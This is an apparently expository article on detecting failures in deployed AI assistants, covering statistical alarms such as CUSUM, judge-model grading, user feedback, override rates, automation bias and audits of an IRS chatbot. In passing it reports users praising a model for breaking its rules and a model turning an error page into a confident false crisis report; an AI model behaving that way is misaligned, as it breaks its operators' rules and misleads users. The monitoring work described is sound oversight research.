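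| Known-answer questions | No | If somebody updates the key | Yes, even if unannounced | No |
| Replay | No | No | Yes, before release | No |
| Parallel running | Only where the versions differ | No | Yes, before release | No |
| Gradual release | Only where the versions differ | No | Yes, while few users are affected | Only if the new version causes it |

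## How quickly an alarm can sound

A supervisor at the benefits office grades 50 answers a day and normally finds two or three wrong. One day there are six. With an error rate of 5%, six or more errors turn up by chance about once every 26 working days, so an alarm at this point may well be false. But if the failure is real, claimants keep getting wrong answers while the supervisor waits for more evidence. Statisticians have studied this trade-off between speed and false alarms since the 1920s, originally for factory production. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this work, called change-point detection, to streams of model answers.

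### Averaging the most recent answers

The simplest alarm averages the last n graded answers and sounds when their accuracy drops below a threshold. Şenol, whose experiments with long conversations produced no reliable early warning, also worked out the smallest drop in accuracy that such an alarm can detect:

δ ≥ ( z₁₋α · σ₀ + z_β · σ₁ ) / √n

σ₀ and σ₁ are the values of √(p(1 − p)) when p is the accuracy before and after the drop, respectively. The first term sets the threshold far enough below normal accuracy to keep the probability of a false alarm at or below α, and the second makes the probability of detection at least β. With a normal accuracy of 0.8, 20 outcomes, α = 5% and β = 80%, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.24. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would set off the alarm only about two times in three. Pooling six conversations at the same turn reduces the smallest detectable drop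 to 0.10, and pooling 18 reduces it to 0.05.

These limits apply to a single check of the data. If the monitor checks 67 times and splits the 5% among the checks, they rise to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. Şenol also simulated the alarm rules. For an 80% chance of detection within 33 turns, accuracy had to fall by about 0.5 when the alarm used a single conversation, and by 0.1 when it pooled 18.

By the same formula, the benefits office can reliably detect a rise in the error rate from one day's 50 grades only if the rate jumps from 5% to about 14% or more. The outdated rule raises it to 6.9%, which takes about 900 grades, or 18 days, to detect. The office would also have to choose the window's length before knowing what kind of failure to expect. A small failure leaves evidence over several weeks that a short window would discard, while a long window would mix the first days of a large failure with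 answers from before it began.

### Adding up the evidence

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, needs no window. It keeps a running total that rises with every wrong answer, falls slightly with every right one, and never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the update rule as

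Wₙ₊₁ = max( 0, Wₙ + log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) )

where f₀(x) is the probability of the latest outcome in normal operation and f₁(x) is its probability after the failure has begun. Suppose the office wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. A wrong answer is twice as likely after the rise, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A right answer is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.

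| Graded answer | Step | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.054 | 0 |
| Right | −0.054 | 0 |
| Wrong | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| Right | −0.054 | 0.639 |
| Right | −0.054 | 0.585 |
| Wrong | +0.693 | 1.278 |
| Wrong | +0.693 | 1.971 |

Each wrong answer raises the total by as much as about 13 right answers lower it. In normal operation there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the total keeps returning to zero. At an error rate of 10% there are only nine right answers for every wrong one, so the total climbs. The total cannot go below zero, so months of good answers before a failure don't delay the alarm.

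An equivalent version in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) adds 1 for each wrong answer and subtracts a constant k for every answer, right or wrong. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, k is set to 0.072, so the total tends to climb only if the error rate exceeds 7.2%. The outdated rule raises the error rate to only 6.9%, so the total would keep falling on average, and the alarm would depend on a chance cluster of wrong answers.

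CUSUM works best only when the real change matches the assumed one, a weakness Wang and Xie (2022) discuss in *Sequential change-point detection*. An office can design it for the smallest rise in the error rate worth detecting, run several versions side by side, or use a variant that estimates the new rate as it goes.

### The shortest possible delay

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, γ, which is the average number of graded answers before an alarm sounds when nothing has changed. If the office accepts one false alarm a year and grades 50 answers every day, γ is 50 · 365 = 18,250.

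The delay also depends on how much each graded answer reveals. The measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average step that CUSUM takes once the failure has begun. For right-or-wrong grades, with an error rate of p₀ before the failure and p₁ after it, the divergence is

I = p₁ · ln( p₁/p₀ ) + (1 − p₁) · ln( (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) )

If the threshold is ln γ and the total climbs by I per answer, the alarm should sound after about

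delay ≈ ln γ / I

graded answers. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no rule can do better than this to a first approximation, and that CUSUM achieves it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result of its kind. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. The criterion is the average delay in the worst case, in which the total is at zero when the failure begins.

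For a rise from 5% to 10%, I is 0.0207. Dividing the logarithm of 18,250, which is 9.81, by I gives a delay of about 475 graded answers, or ten days. For the rise to 6.9% caused by the outdated rule, I is only 0.0034, so the delay is about 2,900 graded answers, or 57 days. In that time the assistant gives out the old reporting period about 5,700 times.

These are first-order figures, and they are too pessimistic. A threshold of ln γ produces fewer false alarms than the office allows, so a lower threshold would do. In simulations in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the first-order formula for CUSUM's average run length was "not especially accurate". A finer approximation treats the running total as a continuous random walk. It first finds the threshold b from

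eᵇ − b − 1 = γ · I₀

where I₀ is the average step downwards in normal operation, before the floor at zero applies. The delay is then

(b + e⁻ᵇ − 1) / I

For the outdated rule, I₀ is 0.0031 and b is about 4.1, which gives about 920 graded answers, or 18 days. The assistant would still give out the old reporting period about 1,800 times. The table applies both approximations to several arrangements, each with a CUSUM designed for the rise in question:

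| Rise in the overall error rate | Grades per day | False alarms | First-order delay | Finer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 50 | One a year | 10 days | 5 days |
| 5% to 6.9% | 50 | One a year | 57 days | 18 days |
| 5% to 6.9% | 50 | One a month | 43 days | 7 days |
| 5% to 6.9% | 500 | One a year | 7 days | 3 days |

Accepting a false alarm every month would save the office about 11 days by the finer estimate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long staff need to investigate an alarm and whether they would still take alarms seriously after several false ones.

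All these figures assume the graders know the new rule. If they mark "30 days" as right, the graded error rate stays at 5% and any alarm would be false. Waiting for answers to be graded adds to the delay.

The office must also know its normal error rate. Even after grading 1,000 answers, its estimate could be off by more than a percentage point in either direction. Suppose the true rate has always been 6%, but the office assumes 5% and designs its CUSUM to detect a rise to 6.9%. By the same approximation, false alarms then come every six or seven weeks instead of once a year.

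### Watching each topic separately

Only 2% of the questions concern the outdated rule, so most of its effect is hard to see in the overall error rate. Suppose the office divides its questions into 50 equally common topics and grades one answer on each topic every day. It still grades 50 answers a day, but each topic now has its own running total. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at one a year, the office can allow each topic one false alarm in 50 years, which is again 18,250 graded answers.

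After the law changes, the error rate for questions about the reporting period rises from 5% to 100%. Each graded answer on that topic then adds ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 towards the alarm threshold of 9.81, so the alarm sounds at the fourth graded answer, after four days and about 400 wrong answers. The stricter limit on each topic delays the alarm only a little, because making false alarms 50 times rarer raises the threshold by ln 50 = 3.9, slightly more than the 3.0 added by one wrong answer.

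In effect, this alarm sounds after four wrong answers in a row on one topic. At a normal error rate of 5%, that happens by chance on one of the 50 topics about once every nine years. Three in a row would happen about every five and a half months, so the office can't set the alarm to give exactly one false alarm a year. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* describes the same problem for a rise in the error rate from 10% to 90%, where no threshold gave an average run length between 400 and 800.

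A rule that requires four errors in a row restarts its count if a grader mistakenly marks one of them correct. A CUSUM designed for an error rate of 50% subtracts only 0.64 for an answer marked correct, so the mistake would not restart it, and it would need five days instead of four.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared a single monitor for all topics with separate monitors for each topic. A cheap judge model scored every answer, and a stronger one scored a sample. Li then lowered the quality of answers on one topic in a way that the cheap judge could not detect. When the drop was mild, the single monitor never detected it, whether the stronger judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. The separate monitors, which shared one false-alarm limit, detected it at all three rates.

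The four-day figure holds only if somebody has defined the right topic beforehand. If questions about the reporting period made up only half of a topic, its error rate would rise to 52.5% and the first-order delay would be 11 days. Dividing the questions by district would not help, because the outdated rule affects every district equally and the small rise would have to be detected from only one grade a day in each. An office that can't predict where failures will occur can monitor the overall rate as well as the topics. Splitting the permitted false alarms equally between the two raises both thresholds by only ln 2, or 0.69.

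### Looking at the results every day

Frequent testing causes false alarms with graded answers, as it does with unlabelled traffic, and staff who watch a dashboard are in effect testing again each time they look at new grades. Li tested a common practice for monitoring a judge model, in which a significance test at the 5% level is repeated on a rolling window after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

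Dividing the 5% among all the looks restores the guarantee, but it is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data and the correction treats each one as a completely new risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that the correction makes a test noticeably less able to detect a real change.

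Anytime-valid methods avoid the problem. Many of them work like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 euro and, before each grade arrives, bets that the error rate has risen above 5%. The money doubles after a wrong answer and shrinks to 0.947 of its value after a right one. If the error rate is still 5%, the bet is fair:

0.05 · 2 + 0.95 · 0.947 = 1

Jean Ville published a theorem in 1939 showing that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 euro into 20. The office can therefore raise an alarm when the total reaches 20 euros and keep the risk of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks.

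The CUSUM steps of +0.693 and −0.054 are the logarithms of 2 and 0.947. Unlike the CUSUM, the bet has no floor, so after 1,000 graded answers in normal operation the gambler's euro has typically shrunk by a factor of about 18 million. If the error rate then rose to 10%, it would take about 800 more graded answers to recover that loss.

The remedy is to start a new bet at every graded answer and raise the alarm as soon as any bet succeeds. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that Lorden's work covers this case too. If each bet has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length is at least 1/δ. With 18,250 graded answers a year, setting δ to 1/18,250 therefore gives an average of no more than one false alarm a year.

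The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested such detectors on real streams of forecasts. They raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, and changing the detector did not help because the data violated the assumption. The paper recommends testing the installed monitor on data that contain no failure and publishing the number of alarms.

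The benefits office could have a similar problem if ten caseworkers ask the same difficult question on the same morning. A sample that included all ten would contain the same error ten times, and CUSUM would count each one as separate evidence. Grading only one question from each group of near-identical questions would reduce this effect.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

An error rate may rise by an amount that is real but too small to justify action. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor lets an organisation set a tolerance. It calculates an upper limit for the error rate before deployment and a lower limit for the error rate since then, and raises an alarm when

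lower limit since deployment > upper limit before deployment + tolerance

The lower limit is anytime-valid, meaning its statistical guarantee holds however often it is checked, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The method needs graded answers, but they can arrive late or in batches.

One experiment monitored a network that reads handwritten digits, using batches of 50 images to test whether its error rate had risen by more than ten percentage points. Some distortions that a person could see clearly did not harm the network's accuracy. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently caused an alarm, although this distortion arguably looks the least serious to a person. A test for any change in the images would have raised alarms for the harmless distortions too.

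The tolerance can make harmful changes harder to detect. In simulations with a tolerance of five points and 1,000 graded examples from before deployment, uncertainty about the original error rate added about 2.5 points to the level that the lower limit had to exceed. At the benefits office, a tolerance of two points on the overall error rate would classify the outdated rule as harmless, because the rule raises that rate by only 1.9 points. The same tolerance applied to each topic would clearly classify the change as harmful.

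When conditions may keep changing, the monitor tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate since monitoring began. It can therefore handle gradual changes without assuming how they develop, but a long healthy period dilutes the effect of a later failure on the average. Suppose the office's assistant has run normally for 100 days when the law changes, and the tolerance is one point. The running average doesn't pass 6% until 111 days after the change, even if the office knows whether every answer is correct. Restarting the average at intervals would shorten the delay, but the office would have to divide its permitted false-alarm risk among the restarts.

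### Adding a judge model's grades

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, adds machine grades to this kind of monitor. At each step, it makes a prediction-powered estimate of the error rate, averages all the estimates made since monitoring began, and puts an anytime-valid lower limit on the average. The weight on the machine grades depends only on earlier data, here the previous 60 steps, so the guarantee against false alarms holds even if those grades are poor.

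In the language-model experiment, a small Qwen model answered benchmark questions on general knowledge, medicine and everyday reasoning. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger Qwen model had also got them wrong. The running error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm around step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. In separate runs without the harder questions, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% limit.

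Alarms came sooner with better judges. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Measured from the start of the failure, the delay fell from about 330 steps with the Qwen model to 250 with GPT-4.1, which is a useful reduction. However, 80 of those 250 steps passed before the running average reached the permitted level.

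Machine grades can also slow the alarm down. Combining them with true labels widens the range of values each step's estimate can take, and the lower limit has to allow for this. The combination is faster only if the judge agrees with the true labels closely enough to offset the wider range.

A change in the judge can cause an alarm too. Li's system therefore has the judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. Because these answers never change, a shift in their grades must come from the judge. When the judge was silently switched from one Gemini version to another, the system recognised the change in all 60 test runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the main alarm, but the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In these tests, the system allowed up to 300 further answers for the regraded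 set to raise its own alarm before it attributed the main alarm to the product. This wait makes a wrong diagnosis less likely but delays the response to a real failure.

### Sudden, gradual and rare failures

The delay law applies to a sudden failure, such as a new model version that doubles the error rate overnight. With 50 grades a day and one false alarm a year, the finer estimate of the delay was about five days. The assistant would give roughly 1,200 extra wrong answers in that time.

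A gradual failure produces only weak evidence at first. Ginart and colleagues note that many real changes take days or weeks, while a busy system may handle thousands of requests an hour. Suppose the office's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day as more self-employed people apply. A CUSUM designed for an error rate of 10% begins to climb only when the rate passes 7.2%, on about day 22, and sounds an alarm around day 40, after about 4,000 additional wrong answers. One designed for 6.9% sounds an alarm around day 30, after about 2,300. An office that keeps recalculating its normal error rate from recent weeks may never get an alarm, because each small rise also raises the rate it treats as normal.

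Rare failures hardly affect the overall error rate. Suppose the assistant begins to wrongly tell one user in 1,000 that a claim has expired. This adds five wrong answers a day and raises the error rate from 5% to 5.1%. The first-order law gives a delay of over 900,000 graded answers, or about 51 years. In practice, the yearly false alarms would come long before that, and none of them would point to the failure.

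A random sample of 50 answers a day would include one of these errors about every 20 days. The office would need to grade about 3,000 answers, or 60 days' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. One example can be enough to justify an alarm if the grader recognises it as a new and serious kind of error, but CUSUM would give it the same weight as any other wrong answer. So the grader has to record what was wrong with the answer, and somebody has to be able to act on a single report.

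## What users and staff notice

In the benefits office, the first person who can spot the outdated rule is a caseworker who has already heard about the new one. When she asks the assistant about the reporting period and reads "30 days", she knows it should be 10. She can catch the error on the morning the law changes, without a graded sample. The claimant asked because she didn't know the rule, so she has little chance of noticing the error.

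How soon a report reaches the people who run the assistant depends on four quantities:

reports per day = wrong answers × share read by someone who knows better × share that person notices × share of those that she reports

Suppose 2% of caseworkers know the new rule on day 0. They often skim, so they notice only half of the outdated answers they receive, and they report one in five of those they notice. The 100 outdated answers a day produce 100 · 0.02 · 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.2 reports a day, or one every five days on average. About 500 outdated answers go out in that time, slightly more than go out before the alarm that monitors each topic separately goes off. The wait can be much longer, with a 5% chance that no report arrives in the first 15 days.

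A report button next to each answer might raise the share of noticed errors that caseworkers report from one in five to four in five, which would cut the average wait for a report to just over a day. Telling caseworkers about the new rule would help more. If 80% of them knew it, the office would get eight reports a day without the button.

### The signals people leave

Explicit feedback is what people give on purpose, such as a rating or a complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour that hints at a reaction, such as asking the same question again. Most of these signals arrive long before any outcome does, but each has its own bias.

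| Signal | What it measures | How soon it arrives | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the user liked the answer | Seconds | Most people don't rate; welcome answers do well |
| Repeated or reworded question | Whether the answer settled the matter | Seconds to minutes | People also refine a question after a good answer |
| Abandoned conversation | Whether the user carried on | Minutes | Satisfied users leave too |
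| Request for a human | Whether the user was willing to rely on the system | Minutes | Some people always prefer a person; a hard-to-find button suppresses requests |
| Edit before use | How far a draft was from what the employee wanted to send | Minutes | Tone and style; lack of time |
| Override | Whether the employee disagreed | Minutes to days | Habit, workload, having to justify the decision |
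| Complaint | Whether somebody felt wronged and knew where to turn | Days to months | Effort, confidence, language |
| Informal remark | Whether a colleague found something odd | Hours to days | Often nobody records it |

An informal remark can be the most useful signal in the table because it may name the fault. If a caseworker writes in the staff chat that the assistant still has the old reporting period, no further diagnosis is needed. But whoever is responsible for the document library might not read the chat.

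### Testing reactions against the quality of answers

Researchers have begun to measure how much users' next messages reveal about the previous answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read just over 100 conversations and looked for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something that was missing. Negative feedback was common in later messages and praise was rare. Their definition is broad and includes requests for a label on a chart's axis. In one of their two collections of chats, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback by this definition, which is too many for its presence to single out the bad answers.

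Finding such feedback automatically is also difficult. When Liu and colleagues gave the task to GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Praise can also mislead. In the other collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its rules, and the users were encouraging it to do so.

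*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) had a better standard of comparison, because users themselves had marked which of ChatGPT's answers dissatisfied them. The data covered 107 conversations with 824 user messages, of which 17.8% followed a dissatisfying answer. The study measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged messages that are real cases as the detector flags more messages. Guessing would score 17.8%. The best detector that read only the user's next message scored 33.1%, and the same model scored 32.0% when it read only ChatGPT's answer, so reading the user's reaction instead of the answer improved detection very little.

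A change in a user's behaviour sometimes revealed more than the message itself. One method that looks for unusual messages scored 20.0% when given only the user's next message and 32.8% when also given the previous one. In one case, a user asked for a profile text for a shop and then replied only "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret without the earlier request.

Dissatisfaction is also different from error. A claimant may dislike a correct answer because it costs her money, or be happy with a wrong one. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort negative feedback from real chats by whether it would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone. The rest was specific to the user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and mentions afterwards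 that it should be vegan.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for reading the feedback that remains. They asked models to improve answers from real conversations with and without the user's comment. A large model fixed the issue in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate because another model judged whether each issue was fixed, and its verdicts on the real chats agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). Comments also helped in experiments with deliberately damaged answers, where agreement was high (0.81), although a model had written those comments.

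The paper also had a strong judge model compare the two revisions directly. When only the revision that used the comment had fixed the issue, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A user's comment can therefore contain information that a judge model lacks. In the benefits office, this makes the caseworker's remark about the new rule more useful than another automated review of the old page.

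None of these studies compares real users' reactions with an expert's judgment of whether each answer was correct. An organisation that wants to use rewording or abandonment as an early warning should first check whether these reactions are more common after wrong answers, using graded answers from its own system.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often users show that something has gone wrong. They used AI models to label 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and the models identified some kind of failure in 62,557. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed.

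The 79% needs careful reading because in 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message, so no reaction could appear in the text. Among conversations with several messages, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but every test was a single exchange without a real user, so the results don't show how people react to current models.

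Silence would be a poor guide to whether an answer is right even if only 50% of wrong answers drew no reaction. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong and 95% of its right answers draw no reaction. If half of the wrong answers also draw none, the probability that an answer is wrong falls from 5% to 2.7% when nobody reacts. If 79% of the wrong answers draw none, it falls only to 4.2%. When the error is the outdated rule, which hardly anyone recognises, silence barely changes the probability.

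Users can object only to errors they recognise. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, describes a correction to the answer "0.30€" because the expected answer was "30 cents", a mistake the student will probably notice quickly. It also describes a fluent but wrong explanation of ordinal variables, which a student has no reason to object to and may learn. In Potts and Sudhof's data, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users tend to be experts and can run the code to see if it works.

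Another problem with ratings is that people like agreeable answers. Saito and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did not always prefer the correct answer. Here the outdated rule is the more agreeable answer, because it gives claimants 30 days to report a change instead of 10. If claimants rated the assistant, the wrong answer might well get more thumbs up than the right one.

A reader who knows the subject can still be very good at detecting failures. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, a person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output. In one, an error page got into the model's input, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu chose incidents that automated checks had missed, which raises the share found by people. The reader had also built the system, and still took weeks to discover some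 of the failures.

### Edits and overrides

Employees who use AI drafts leave a more detailed record than members of the public do, because software can compare the draft with the final text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 529 of 919 replies, and in 57% of those they kept at most a tenth of its text.

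A draft can be correct and still be heavily edited. In one example, the AI drafted a reply advising a patient to wait until three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending in a stool sample. The clinician's version opened with sympathy, added what would happen if the result was high, and recommended waiting four weeks. A count of changed words would give the sympathy more weight than the change from three weeks to four. Tracking changes to numbers, dates, names and conditions separately from changes in wording would be more useful for early detection.

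Unused drafts are also an ambiguous sign of failure. At a large health system in New York City, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Changes to the prompt raised use from 12% to 20%, so the rate does depend on what the drafts contain. But the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, and those drafts went unused without anyone rejecting them as wrong.

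People also differ in how much they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, included 141 users of AI note-taking software. Of these users, 41% reported correcting nearly all of their notes and 16% reported correcting a tenth or fewer. An office that compares this week's edit rate with last week's could therefore mistake a change in who was on duty for a change in the AI. Comparing each employee's edit rate with their own past rate avoids this.

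A falling override rate is especially easy to misread. Let e be the share of wrong answers, c the share of those that staff catch, and f the share of right answers that they reject by mistake. The override rate is then

r = e · c + (1 − e) · f

which has the same form as the apparent error rate of a judge model. Suppose r falls from 4.9% to 3.45% at the benefits office. Either of the following changes would produce exactly that fall:

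| | Before | Better answers | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (e) | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Wrong answers caught (c) | 60% | 60% | 31% |
| Right answers rejected (f) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Override rate (r) | 4.9% | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| Wrong answers used per day | 100 | 50 | About 170 |

A manager who sees only the override rate might report an improvement while the number of wrong answers in use rises by 70%. To tell whether the system is making fewer errors or staff are catching fewer of them, the office has to measure the error rate (e) from a graded sample or test staff to find the share of errors they catch (c).

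The outdated rule barely affects the override rate. When 2% of caseworkers know the law has changed and notice the outdated rule half the time, they reject one more answer a day, which raises the rate by 0.02 percentage points. Requiring caseworkers to give a reason for each override would help far more, because they would name the new law.

### How often people catch wrong advice

The share of wrong answers that staff catch varies widely between experiments. A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, resembles ordinary office work. In it, 20 primary care physicians dealt with 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts without any edit, according to a summary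 by the medical reference service epocrates, and 13 to 15 of them handled the errors inadequately. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reports, but 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Radiologists did badly in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and erred on nearly a third of the later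 cases.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of the 560 assessments with advice (7%), they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often they switched to a wrong judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. People switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than that.

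The figures differ partly because they have different denominators. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, while the figures for the physicians and radiologists cover only cases with wrong advice. It probably also matters that the pathology experts and the cadets had committed to a judgement before they saw the AI's, whereas the physicians started from a finished draft. A caseworker who consults the assistant is usually in the physicians' position, or a worse one, because she asks when she has no answer of her own.

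Motivation may explain some of the rest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies in which experts did work that matched their real jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. However, the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were doing a familiar task, though without a real patient.

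Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not seem to be enough to protect users from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that ran from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did. Physicians whose suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

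The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An organisation can change the effort required more easily than it can change attitudes. If caseworkers in the benefits office can accept an answer with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, the override rate will understate how often they disagree.

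Careful checking can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Planted errors

The experiments above measured vigilance by planting errors, and an organisation can do the same in its daily work. Airport security already does this. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software records a hit and shows that the threat was artificial. If she lets the bag through, it notifies her that she missed a test item. Real bombs are too rare to show how well a screener is working, but a few hundred artificial threats give a usable hit rate.

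Suppose the benefits office plants 40 wrong answers in a month and the caseworkers catch 24 of them. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. If the caseworkers also reported 90 genuine errors that month, the office can estimate how many there were in the answers they handled:

genuine errors ≈ genuine errors caught / catch rate = 90 / 0.60 = 150

The interval for the catch rate gives a total of between about 120 and 200. Software engineers use the same calculation, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

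The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones. Caseworkers may catch every absurd benefit amount but still miss every outdated rule. The office could test this better by planting answers that quote rules changed in recent months. This would show how quickly news of a legal change reaches staff, the factor that most affected the time to the first report. Somebody has to know about a change before they can plant an error about it, so planted errors measure how well staff detect failures but do not find new ones.

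One practical objection is that a caseworker on the telephone may read a planted answer aloud before the software can reveal that it is wrong, and the claimant may act on it. The office could restrict planted errors to written replies and have the software hold each reply until it has shown the caseworker the correct version. The office also has to mark planted answers in its logs, or they will show up in the error rate and the complaints.

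The measured catch rate may also be too high. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Planted errors make errors more common, so staff may be more alert during the test than they would be without it. If an office runs the programme permanently, any extra alertness also helps staff catch genuine errors.

The objection that I would expect to decide the matter in many workplaces is about trust.

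Employees may feel that their employer is trying to trick them by planting errors in an AI assistant's answers, particularly if the results affect their appraisals. Planted errors also give them a reason to distrust the assistant when it is right, so they would reject more correct answers as well as catch more wrong ones. An office can reduce the resentment by announcing the programme, revealing each planted error immediately and reporting results for teams instead of individuals.

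### Two audits of what went unmeasured

Feedback helps only if an organisation collects and reads it. In June 2026, two US inspectors general reported on agencies that had not done so.

*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examines two chat services in the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) department that deals with unpaid tax and missing returns. One is a chatbot introduced in December 2021, and the other is a live chat with employees. The chatbot gives pre-written responses and does not use generative AI, but the feedback problems would be the same if it did.

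Chatbot sessions ended with two questions about whether the information had helped, with no room for comments. Taxpayers then saw a message thanking them and stating that the IRS was collecting their answers to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed them. Live chat had offered no survey since September 2022.

The IRS recorded how live chats ended, but its categories were a poor measure of the quality of the answers. "Resolved" included chats in which the employee referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration counted 54% of about 636,000 live chats in 2023 and 2024 as unresolved. The unresolved chats included 136,838 that taxpayers abandoned before reaching an employee. The IRS excluded these from its own analysis, and without them the unresolved share would have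 been about 42%.

Abandoned chats tripled, from 33,781 in 2023 to 103,057 in 2024. The rise could have served as a warning, but it is unclear of what, because the system did not record why people left. Managers suggested that people left because of long waits or because they could not get account information without verifying their identity. The counts were also unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed three.

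The auditors found faults in the chatbot by using it. In March 2025 they tested 206 paths through its menus and found 29 with responses that needed improvement, such as broken links or a form without instructions. They also tried 53 search terms, and the chatbot failed to recognise or inadequately answered 44 of them, in some cases by displaying program code. Any taxpayer could have seen these faults when the chatbot answered. The agency reported correcting the broken links and inadequate responses after TIGTA notified it in June 2025.

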